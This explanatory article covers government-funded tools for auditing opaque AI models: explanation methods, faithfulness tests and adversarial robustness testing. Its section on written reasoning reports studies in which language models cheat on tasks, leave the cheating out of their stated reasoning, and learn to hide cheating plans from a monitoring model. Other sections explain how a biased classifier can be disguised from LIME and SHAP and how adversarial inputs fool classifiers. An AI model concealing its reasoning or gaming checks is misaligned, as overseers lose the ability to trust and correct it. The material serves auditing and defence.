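# Government programmes for auditing AI systems, and the question of who could audit opaque learned models

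## What an audit of a learned system is

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules a person wrote. Spam filters, face recognition and chatbots are examples. In an audit of such a system, someone uses evidence to judge a stated claim about it against stated criteria, and answers for the verdict. Two US government research agencies, DARPA (since 2017) and IARPA (since 2019), have paid universities and companies to build tools for the technical side of that work. Some of the tools explain a model's decisions. Others test whether an attacker can fool it, search it for planted behaviour or put mathematical bounds on its errors. How useful they are to an auditor also depends on matters that no tool can settle, such as how much of a system its owner lets an outsider see.

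Suppose a county road department buys an image classifier from a vendor to label photographs of bridges "cracked" or "sound". The vendor says the classifier finds 95 of every 100 cracks. Nobody in the department knows machine learning, the vendor will not disclose the program's inner workings, and a missed crack could bring down a bridge.

### Why weights do not read like source code

The classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple cut-off to another layer, which does the same. This repeats until the last layer produces a score for each label. A training procedure sets the weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. During training, the classifier labels thousands of photographs for which the developer already has the right answers,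 and after each batch the procedure shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have reduced the errors.

Even small networks have many weights, and large language models have billions. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for handwritten digits that takes in 784 pixels, has two layers of 32 units and chooses among ten labels. Such a network has about 26,000 weights and, after training, labels 96.7% of test images correctly.

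If an engineer had written the crack detector by hand, the rule for cracks would be a line in the source code, perhaps a minimum width of two millimetres. A reader could find the line, judge it and change it. In the trained classifier, no single weight represents crack width, and the network may have arrived at a method that no engineer would think of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which covers research into the inner workings of trained networks, gives the example of a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned to use a Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

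Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, recently compared the two kinds of program. They had GPT-6 Astra, a large language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without training it. Two language models then translated those weights into Python code without running the network, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations that the team tried. The translation worked because the network was already a program, in which Astra had set about 4% of the weights and left the rest at zero. Training by trial and error on the same game sets nearly all of them.

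Astra worked out much less from trained networks. The team trained networks on three further games and showed Astra the raw weights. It could tell where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. For Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles that pop out of holes, Astra located all nine holes and named the game, but it thought the player avoids the action that hits a mole. In all 10 runs of another test, it identified a small language model that the team had poisoned during training, but it never found the word that triggered the bad behaviour. These results come from a three-day sprint on small networks with few runs, so they describe weight-reading in November 2026 and set no limit for later models. For the road department, though, what the classifier counts as a crack is the kind of information that Astra missed.

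### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Philosophers call a method opaque when a person can see its inputs and outputs but not why one leads to the other. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reports three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016: corporate or state secrecy, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and the scale or complexity of the system itself. The road department faces all three. A contract clause or a court order can end secrecy, and the department can hire someone who knows machine learning, but neither step reduces the model's scale or complexity.

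A system can be secret without being complex. Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on work by Cynthia Rudin, note that COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is closed to outsiders because a company owns it, but that its documentation indicates a person could understand how it works. Lack of expertise is harder to separate from scale. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who could in principle understand a model may fail in practice because it has too many weights and connections for anyone to go through.

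Researchers disagree about how much of a model's opacity comes from its scale. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats opacity as intrinsic to large networks and holds that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a given output. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that technical opacity is often overstated. They criticize deliberate secrecy, which companies defend by citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system.

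The two positions address different questions. The vendor may well be unable to explain why the classifier labelled one photograph "sound", but it can still say which photographs it trained the classifier on, and how often the classifier misses cracks in steel and in concrete. The model's opacity is therefore no reason to refuse a request for the error rates. Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies can disclose such error rates without helping competitors or cheats, and that a suspicious pattern in them should oblige the company to disclose more.

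### Claim, criterion, evidence, auditor

No one can yet audit the vendor's claim about 95 cracks in 100, because it leaves out which photographs it covers. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires a robustness claim to name the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions and the measure of success. For the bridges, the claim might be that this version of the classifier finds at least 95% of cracks wider than two millimetres in daylight photographs from the department's own cameras, with up to a stated amount of image noise. The conditions matter because robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others, so a classifier that copes with image noise may still fail in fog.

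A criterion sets the line between pass and fail, and it must also settle whether the claim being tested is presumed true or false. Suppose the auditor tries 100 photographs of cracked bridges and the classifier finds 93 of the cracks. If the true rate is 95%, almost one such test in four would give a result that low or lower. The result therefore gives the auditor no good ground to reject the claim if it was presumed true, or to accept it if it was presumed false. For this reason, Cen and Alur propose in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* to run audits as statistical hypothesis tests. They compare the starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on the other side.

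Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use a dispute over the COMPAS program to show that analysts without an agreed specification can reach opposite verdicts from the same records. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the program's false positive rates differed by race, where a false positive is a person marked as likely to reoffend who does not. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each group.

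Evidence includes test results, logs, monitoring data, documents and development records. Some of it is easy to rig. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal, and similarly, a vendor who knows which photographs the auditor will use could tune the classifier to them. Evidence can also go out of date. If the department buys new cameras, last year's test results come from conditions that no longer hold.

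The last part is a person or body that signs the verdict and can be held accountable for a bad one. As Cen and Alur note, financial auditors answer to a government-backed board in the United States and to the Financial Reporting Council in Britain.

Evaluations, red-team exercises and explanations supply material for an audit but are not audits themselves. An evaluation runs the classifier on a set of photographs and reports a score. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish such tests from an audit, which judges whether the observations they yield are adequate for the claim and states how far that judgement applies. In a red-team exercise, people act as attackers and look for a photograph that makes the classifier fail. Finding one may refute the claim, but a week without finding any could mean that the classifier is robust or that the team is weak. An explanation gives a reason for a single output,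 for instance by shading the part of the photograph that counted most towards "sound". Most such explanations are post-hoc, which means that a separate method produces them after the decision, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* warns that they rationalise the output rather than reconstruct how the model reached it.

### Levels of access and kinds of auditor

The evidence an auditor can gather depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs x₁ to x_N and observe the outputs f(x₁) to f(x_N). The road department already has this access, since it can run the system on any photograph. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as logs or the probability behind a label. A photograph labelled "sound" with a probability of 51% deserves a second look, while one at 99% may not. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights, the architecture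 and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a photograph.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: the training photographs, the code, the documents, the vendor's test results and the staff who can answer questions about them. It is a separate kind of access, not a higher level of access to the model itself, because an auditor might read every test report in the vendor's files without ever looking inside the model. Researchers disagree about how much of this access an audit needs.

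A first-party auditor belongs to the developer, such as the vendor's own quality team. A second-party auditor is the customer, here the road department, or someone acting for it. A third-party auditor is neither developer nor customer, and may be a regulator, a university laboratory or an audit firm. Cen and Alur use "third-party" more narrowly, for auditors whom the audited organisation does not hire, and call a hired outsider "external". Under the broader definition, a firm that the vendor pays is still a third party, but the fee matters when judging its independence.

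Vadlamani and colleagues describe the access each kind of auditor typically gets. Internal teams have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Outside researchers and civil society groups have only black-box access. The list is a classification, not a survey, but it describes an awkward arrangement in which the people best placed to look inside a model mostly have an interest in the result.

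### How DARPA and IARPA programmes run

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is a US Department of Defense agency that funds risky long-term research. The United States set it up in response to the launch of Sputnik in 1957. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, does similar work for the intelligence agencies. Both fund tools, but they don't audit companies and can't order a vendor to open its files.

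According to DARPA's *Program Managers* page, a programme starts with its manager, who conceives the work, sets its milestones and typically stays for less than five years. The manager must first answer the Heilmeier Catechism, eight standing questions about whether the risk is worth taking. DARPA then publishes a solicitation, usually a "broad agency announcement", which describes the research problem and the criteria for choosing proposals. The winning teams, called performers, work on separate parts of the problem, called technical areas, in phases with milestones. A separate test team measures what the performers build, so that they do not assess their own work.

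DARPA formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015, briefed prospective bidders on 11 August 2016 and funded research from 2017 to 2021. XAITK, the website of the programme's toolkit, lists three technical areas: explainable models and their interfaces, the psychology of explanation, and evaluation. For GARD, its later programme on deceptive inputs, DARPA planned several awards in one technical area and a single award in the other, according to the solicitation *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one GARD team in a four-year effort.

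An outside auditor can use much of the resulting work. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* page says the agency places no publication restrictions on fundamental research, and DARPA released GARD's testbed, datasets and tools to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). The same policy lets DARPA withhold the performance characteristics of military systems. The road department's auditor could download the test software but might never learn how a military classifier scored on it.

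DARPA's Model-Agnostic Detection of Bias (MAD-Bias) was a call to small businesses rather than a full programme. It closed on 12 March 2025. Researchers usually look for bias in a model together with the data that trained it. In its Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) notice, DARPA instead asked for ways to find bias in a dataset regardless of which model is later trained on it, perhaps from the geometry of the data. The first phase called for a proof of concept and a final report at month six.

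In the bridge example, such a method might reveal, before anyone trains a classifier, that nearly all the training photographs show dry concrete. It would need outside-the-box access to the photographs, and it could not show the department how the finished classifier handles wet steel. DARPA also left the criterion open. Its *Model-Agnostic Detection of Bias (MAD-Bias) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) told bidders that they could address any subset of bias types and left the choice of metrics to the performer. An auditor would therefore have to choose both the types of bias to look for and the metrics.

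| Programme | Agency | Years | Question asked | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | DARPA | 2017–2021 | Can a system explain its decisions so that users understand it and trust it appropriately? | Toolkit of explanation software |
| GARD | DARPA | Solicited 2019 | Can defences protect a model against inputs altered to deceive it? | Public testbed, datasets and tools |
| SABER | DARPA | Solicited 2025 | Can an attacker defeat military AI under field conditions? | Planned red team with its own tools |
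| TrojAI | IARPA | From 2019 | Does a trained model contain planted behaviour? | Detectors, and collections of clean and trojaned models to test them on |
| AIQ | DARPA | From 2024 | Can mathematics guarantee what a model will and will not do? | Methods for measuring and bounding capability |
| CLARA | DARPA | Mid-2020s | Can machine learning be joined to logical reasoning that people can check? | Methods for building such combined systems |
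| MAD-Bias | DARPA | Call closed 2025 | Can bias in a dataset be found whatever model later uses it? | Planned proof of concept, then a prototype |

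## Explanation as evidence and DARPA's XAI programme

DARPA designed the XAI programme for people who have to act on a learned system's output. The solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), gives two examples: an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm recommended some activity for investigation, and a test operator of an autonomous system who needs to know why it acts as it does before deciding how to use it. An explanation that helps these users do their jobs may still be poor evidence for an auditor, who has to give a formal verdict on the system.

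### What DARPA asked for

Older AI programs reasoned in logical steps over symbols that people could more or less read, and a trace of those steps served as the explanation. But these programs were expensive to build and failed in real-world conditions. The methods that replaced them learn from data and perform better, but they leave no readable trace.

DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In its solicitation, it described deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, as the most accurate and least explainable approach, and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, as the opposite. It therefore funded a range of methods so that later developers could choose their own balance between the two. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe three strategies. "Deep explanation" modifies a deep network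 so that it learns features a person can name, or generates explanations along with its answers. "Interpretable models" have a structure that people can follow, such as a list of rules. "Model induction" leaves the original model unchanged, experiments on it from outside and fits a simpler model to its behaviour.

Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems that joined a model to an explanation interface, and each team worked in one or both of two challenge areas. In data analytics, a system classifies events in video, images and text for an analyst. In autonomy, a system learns by trial and error to control a simulated vehicle or play a strategy game, and an operator decides which tasks to delegate to it. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. According to this team, an explanation changes the user's mental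 model, their idea of how the system works, and a better mental model can improve the user's work and their judgement of when to rely on the system.

The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Its framework had people do a task with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a standard system that could not produce them. Testers then measured the users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. Gunning and Aha hold that evaluators should assess an explanation by how it helps its users. None of their measures compares an explanation directly with the computation inside the model. The closest is a test in which users predicted what the system would do in new situations, since a false explanation should make those predictions less accurate.

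### Three methods

Boston University researchers built one of the programme's best-known tools with part of its money. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a way to make a saliency map, a picture in which colour marks how much each part of a photograph counted towards the model's answer. Take a photograph that the bridge classifier labels "cracked". RISE blacks out random parts of it, records the classifier's score for "cracked", and repeats this thousands of times with different parts hidden. The saliency of a pixel λ is then roughly the average score over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible:

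S(λ) ≈ 1 / (N · E[M]) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here I is the photograph and f is the classifier's score. Each of the N masks Mᵢ has a 1 where a pixel stays visible and a 0 where it is hidden. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the photograph by the mask, pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the share of trials in which a pixel is visible.

Suppose there are only four trials, scoring 0.9 with the crack and the sky visible, 0.8 with only the crack, 0.1 with only the sky, and 0.1 with neither. The crack gets (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 and the sky gets (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50. The sky's value is well above zero only because the crack was also visible in one of its two trials, so a reader should compare values across a map rather than interpret each one on its own.

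Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a coarse grid of 7 by 7 squares, enlarge it smoothly and shift it at random, because hiding pixels one by one can make the score jump for no good reason and would take far more trials. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. In a photograph of a flock of sheep, one network also reported a cow, and the map showed that it had mistaken the black sheep for a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues call RISE a black-box method, but it needs the score behind each label, so the access is grey-box. The road department could run it if the vendor's software displays those scores.

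A saliency map shows which part of an image mattered but not what the network detected there. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for finding this out, which requires white-box access. The method examines one unit at a time, a unit being a small filter that produces a number for every position in an image. The researchers run many images through the network and mark the regions where the unit's activation is in its top 1%. A separate program marks where each of a long list of concepts appears in the same images. For each concept, the researchers divide the area where the two markings overlap by the total area they cover, and they label the unit with the concept that gives the highest ratio.

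Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied this to a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using a list of 1,825 concepts. The training photographs had no object labels, but one unit in the last convolutional layer had become an aeroplane detector. Its overlap with actual aeroplanes was only 9%, but a threshold on that unit distinguished aeroplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

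A match between a unit and a concept is only a correlation, so the team also switched units off. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all the scenes hardly changed. This gives an auditor much better evidence than the labels alone, because it shows that the network depends on those units. But units can be labelled only with concepts on the list. If "rust stain" is missing from it, an auditor could overlook a bridge classifier's reliance on rust.

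Oregon State University worked on agents, systems that learn by trial and error. An agent estimates the total future score that each possible action would bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. The team had the agent learn a separate estimate for each type of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly ones, and displayed these estimates as bars. The agent chooses by adding up the same estimates, so the bars show values used in the decision rather than a reconstruction of it.

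### What the user studies found

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested the reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple war game, tried to predict each one, and then described how the agent worked. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Everyone who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than everyone who did not (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). No group showed signs of getting better at predicting the agent during the session.

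The agent also wrongly predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. About half of the participants saw the bars, so most of those who could have spotted the fault missed it.

The team then changed how people used the explanations by adapting the after-action review, a US Army routine from the 1970s (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*). Users state what they expect the agent to do, watch what it does, then write down why they think it did so and what they would change. In the final study, experienced players looked for ten flaws in the reasoning of an agent that played a version of StarCraft II. Those who followed the routine filed 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for those who did not (p < 0.0001). They also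 found more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Both groups had the same explanations, so the improvement came from the procedure. An auditor who buys explanation software without a review procedure may therefore benefit much less from it.

In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021, the programme's manager, Turek, reviewed its results. About 12,700 people took part in user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped most when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations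 alone did. The slides give no effect sizes for these findings, so an auditor can't tell from them how much the explanations helped.

Two of Turek's other examples matter more for an audit. In the first, radiologists saw examples chosen to show how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung, and could then predict the algorithm's answers better than they could diagnose the condition. This is close to what an auditor wants, because it concerns the system's behaviour rather than the user's comfort with it. The second, a technique called Guided Zoom, counts against DARPA's assumed trade-off. It compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the model used in training, and can correct the first answer. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

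Users' opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to its value. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlighted text helped them. They were more confident but made statistically worse decisions.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

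An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the model's output. A plausible explanation may be enough for an operator as long as the results are good, but an auditor needs a faithful one. XAI allowed both kinds. In its solicitation, DARPA suggested that model-induction methods might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

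People cannot judge whether a map is faithful by looking at it. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a photograph "car" because it recognises the road. A faithful map would highlight the road, but a person who expected it to highlight the car would mark it wrong. They proposed a "deletion" test that works without a human judge. It removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the model's score. If the map is faithful, the score should drop quickly, and the area under the curve should be small. For one network, the average area was 0.108 with RISE and 0.122 with LIME, which both work from outside the network, and 0.123 with Grad-CAM, which uses its internals. The margins are small, and RISE had an advantage because it makes its maps by blacking out pixels, as the test does.

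Any such test must replace the removed pixels with something, and the choice affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label a round patch on a blank background as a balloon. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that the fill colour also depends on whether the mask is applied before or after the image is preprocessed. An auditor who reports a deletion score should therefore also report what replaced the pixels.

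Researchers still use RISE to check other methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tests explanations of models that detect manufacturing defects, a task much like finding cracks in bridges, and uses RISE as a control. If an explanation method designed for a particular kind of network is no more faithful than RISE, using the network's internals has gained nothing. An auditor can apply the same reasoning when deciding whether to press a vendor for white-box access.

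Some saliency maps hardly depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Maps based on plain gradients (how much the score moves when a pixel changes slightly) did change, and so did Grad-CAM's, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed much the same even with the upper layers randomised. Some methods also produced sensible-looking maps for networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

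Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture. A crack is an edge, so a map that only traces outlines would highlight the crack in every photograph, even if the classifier had based its answer on the colour of the concrete. The randomisation test would expose this, but the road department would need the vendor to run it or hand over the weights.

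### How a biased classifier can pass

The methods that failed Adebayo's checks misled people unintentionally, but a dishonest developer can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with two of the most widely used post-hoc methods. LIME makes many altered copies of a single case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The inputs with the largest weights in that formula become the explanation. SHAP credits each input with its average effect on the output over many combinations of inputs, replacing the omitted inputs with values from other records. Both methods therefore test the model mostly on cases that never occurred.

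Their altered records often look artificial. LIME may produce a defendant with 2.7 previous convictions, and SHAP may combine one person's age with another's criminal history. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell such records from real ones and put it in front of two classifiers:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and g(x) if it does not

One experiment used the records behind the COMPAS dispute. The biased classifier f predicted risk from race alone, while the innocent classifier g used a column of random values. The detector passed real defendants' records to f and most of LIME's altered copies to g. LIME therefore fitted its formula mostly to g's outputs and ranked the random column as the most important. The attack often worked on SHAP too, though less reliably when g used two harmless columns instead of one. The bridge vendor could use the same method against RISE,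 since a photograph with half its area blacked out is easy to recognise.

The system must be biased on real records to discriminate against real people, so an auditor who runs actual cases through it and compares the results by race will find the disparity, whatever LIME's explanations show. Someone who reads the source code may also find the detector. More realistic altered records would make the attack harder, but an auditor who relies on explanations alone cannot know whether the developer's detector can still tell those records from real ones.

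### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the people who receive it do not know whether it is wrong for them.

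Rudin also rejects the trade-off on which DARPA built its programme, and reprints the solicitation's graph, labelling it a fictional depiction of that trade-off. DARPA did not base the graph on measurements, and Gunning and Aha call their own version "notional". Rudin's main counterexample is a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 factors.

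A court can read those rules in a minute, and a defence lawyer would need no software to object that the first one penalises young men as a group. Outsiders can argue about an interpretable model's rules themselves, rather than someone's account of them, though the model may still be unfair or wrong.

The usual reply is that Rudin's example is an easy case. Criminal records are tables with a few meaningful columns, whereas a photograph is a grid of millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone. No one can write a three-line rule over pixels that finds cracks. Rudin accepts that images are harder, but points to a network from her own group, presented in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019). It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored patches from training photographs, and displays the patches it used. In response, *This Looks Like That...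 Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that image compression people barely notice could change the network's similarity scores for patches. A person looking at the patches may therefore see a different resemblance from the one the network used.

Rudin's argument is strongest where a simple model has been tried and does as well as an opaque one, and an auditor can ask for proof that the developer tried one. Nobody has built an inherently interpretable system that matches the leading large language models, so the argument is weakest for them. DARPA returned to transparent design in its later CLARA programme.

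### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Nothing guarantees that this text includes everything that influenced the answer, even though it looks like the explanation DARPA wanted, written in plain words before the decision. A model learns to write reasoning in training, as it learns to write anything else.

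*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The team also trained a model in six environments where it could cheat. It learned to cheat almost every time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the cheat in fewer than 2% of cases.

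Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These models are now well over a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's apparent faithfulness also differed greatly between the two tests, so an auditor should not quote a single faithfulness score for a model without describing the test.

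The research organisation METR objected that simple hints make the problem look worse than it is, because a model can follow a remark about a professor without having to work anything out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR made the hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning then almost always showed that the models had used the hints. On this view, written reasoning is better evidence about a long plan than about a small bias. An auditor reading it might well find a multi-step scheme to cheat but miss a slight preference for applicants of one sex.

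Developers can also make this evidence unreliable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, used one model to monitor another's reasoning on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating than it did from the actions alone, because the reasoning often stated the plan openly. When the team penalised the model in training for stating such plans, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. Reasoning that shows no sign of cheating may therefore come from a model that does not cheat or from one trained not to mention it. An auditor could not tell which from the transcript, and would need outside-the-box access to the developer's training records.

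## Robustness testing and DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

Robustness testing examines how a model handles inputs that somebody might prepare to fool it, whereas an explanation concerns an input the model has already received. In the bridge example, a contractor who wants to avoid paying for a repair might stick something on the concrete so that the classifier labels a cracked bridge "sound". The road department needs to know how easily that could work.

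### Adversarial examples

Let f be the classifier and x a photograph that it labels correctly, so that f(x) = y, where y is the true label. An adversarial example is an altered photograph x′ that meets two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The first condition keeps x′ within a distance ε (epsilon) of x, and the second means the classifier mislabels x′. The tester has to choose ε small enough that the true label stays the same, because a change large enough to remove the crack from the photograph would make "sound" the correct label.

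Distance can be measured in several ways, and one common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 steps, which a person would hardly notice. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, mentions a famous case in which researchers added a little noise to a picture of a panda and the system took it for a gibbon.

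Physical attacks usually make larger changes to a smaller area. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, described a printed sticker that could make a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. Such a sticker, or patch, may change a pixel from black to white, a change of 255 when the limit is 8, even if the patch covers only a small corner of the picture. A classifier that withstands faint noise may therefore fail against a patch, so a robustness claim needs to include both the distance measure and the value of ε.

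### What GARD set out to do

DARPA created GARD because most earlier defences worked only against the attacks they were designed to stop. The programme's solicitation described one promising approach, adversarial training, which trains a model on slightly altered inputs. This protects the model against alterations up to a set size, however the attacker finds them, but it is slow, and attacks based on a different measure of size still succeed. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for comparing those defences in realistic scenarios.

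It also set numerical targets. Let N be the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. GARD's two main scores were:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM, the "defense figure of merit", is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. DIBD, the "defense improvement over baseline defense", divides the new defence's gain in accuracy by the existing defence's. If an attack cuts the bridge classifier's accuracy from 95% to 15%, and an existing defence brings it back to 35% and a new one to 75%, the new defence has a DFOM of 60/80 = 0.75 and a DIBD of 60/20 = 3. Those scores would beat DARPA's second-phase targets for images, which were 0.7 and 2. But the final DFOM target was 0.95, so accuracy under attack would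 have to exceed 91%, close to the 95% achieved without an attack.

It is unclear whether any defence got that far. In March 2024, Turek said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against both noise and physical attacks, but DefenseScoop reports no scores. The programme was winding down by then, and DARPA had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

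### Armory and the other public tools

The December 2021 public release had four main parts, built by researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that one of them, the Armory testbed, was for people who test AI systems, including systems their organisation has bought from someone else, which is the road department's position.

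Armory tests a model in a scenario, which combines a task, a dataset and an attack. It runs the model on the original data and on data altered by the attack, then compares the results. The attacks and the code that connects them to the model come largely from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), while MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios. DARPA explained when it released the tools that testers can change a scenario and run it again to see whether a defence still works. Some attacks need the model's weights, so an auditor with only black-box access can't use them.

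ART is a software library that began outside GARD and is meant mainly for developers. It covers four kinds of threat: evasion (altering the inputs to a finished model), poisoning (corrupting its training data), extraction (copying the model) and inference (working out facts about the training data). APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText) is a dataset for measuring how well physical patches fool object detectors, which are programs that locate objects in a picture. It gives researchers a common set of patches so they can repeat one another's tests.

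Google contributed a collection of "test dummies", defences already known to be broken. Each represents a common idea for protecting a model, and users practise working out why it fails. DARPA thought this training necessary because researchers often believed a defence would work against many attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it.

### Testing by an attacker who knows the defence

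The main lesson of this period is that testers should design their attacks with the specific defence in mind. Suppose the bridge vendor adds a step that slightly blurs each photograph before it reaches the classifier. An attack designed for the original classifier adds faint noise, which the blur removes, so the defence appears to work. An attacker who knows about the blur will look for alterations that survive it, and may well find some. Researchers call this second kind of test adaptive.

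Keeping the blur secret may not protect the vendor's system. GARD's solicitation also covers "blind" attacks, in which the attacker knows little about the system and cannot query it. These attacks can succeed because an alteration that fools one model sometimes fools another. DARPA therefore warned that they defeat defences that only hide the model.

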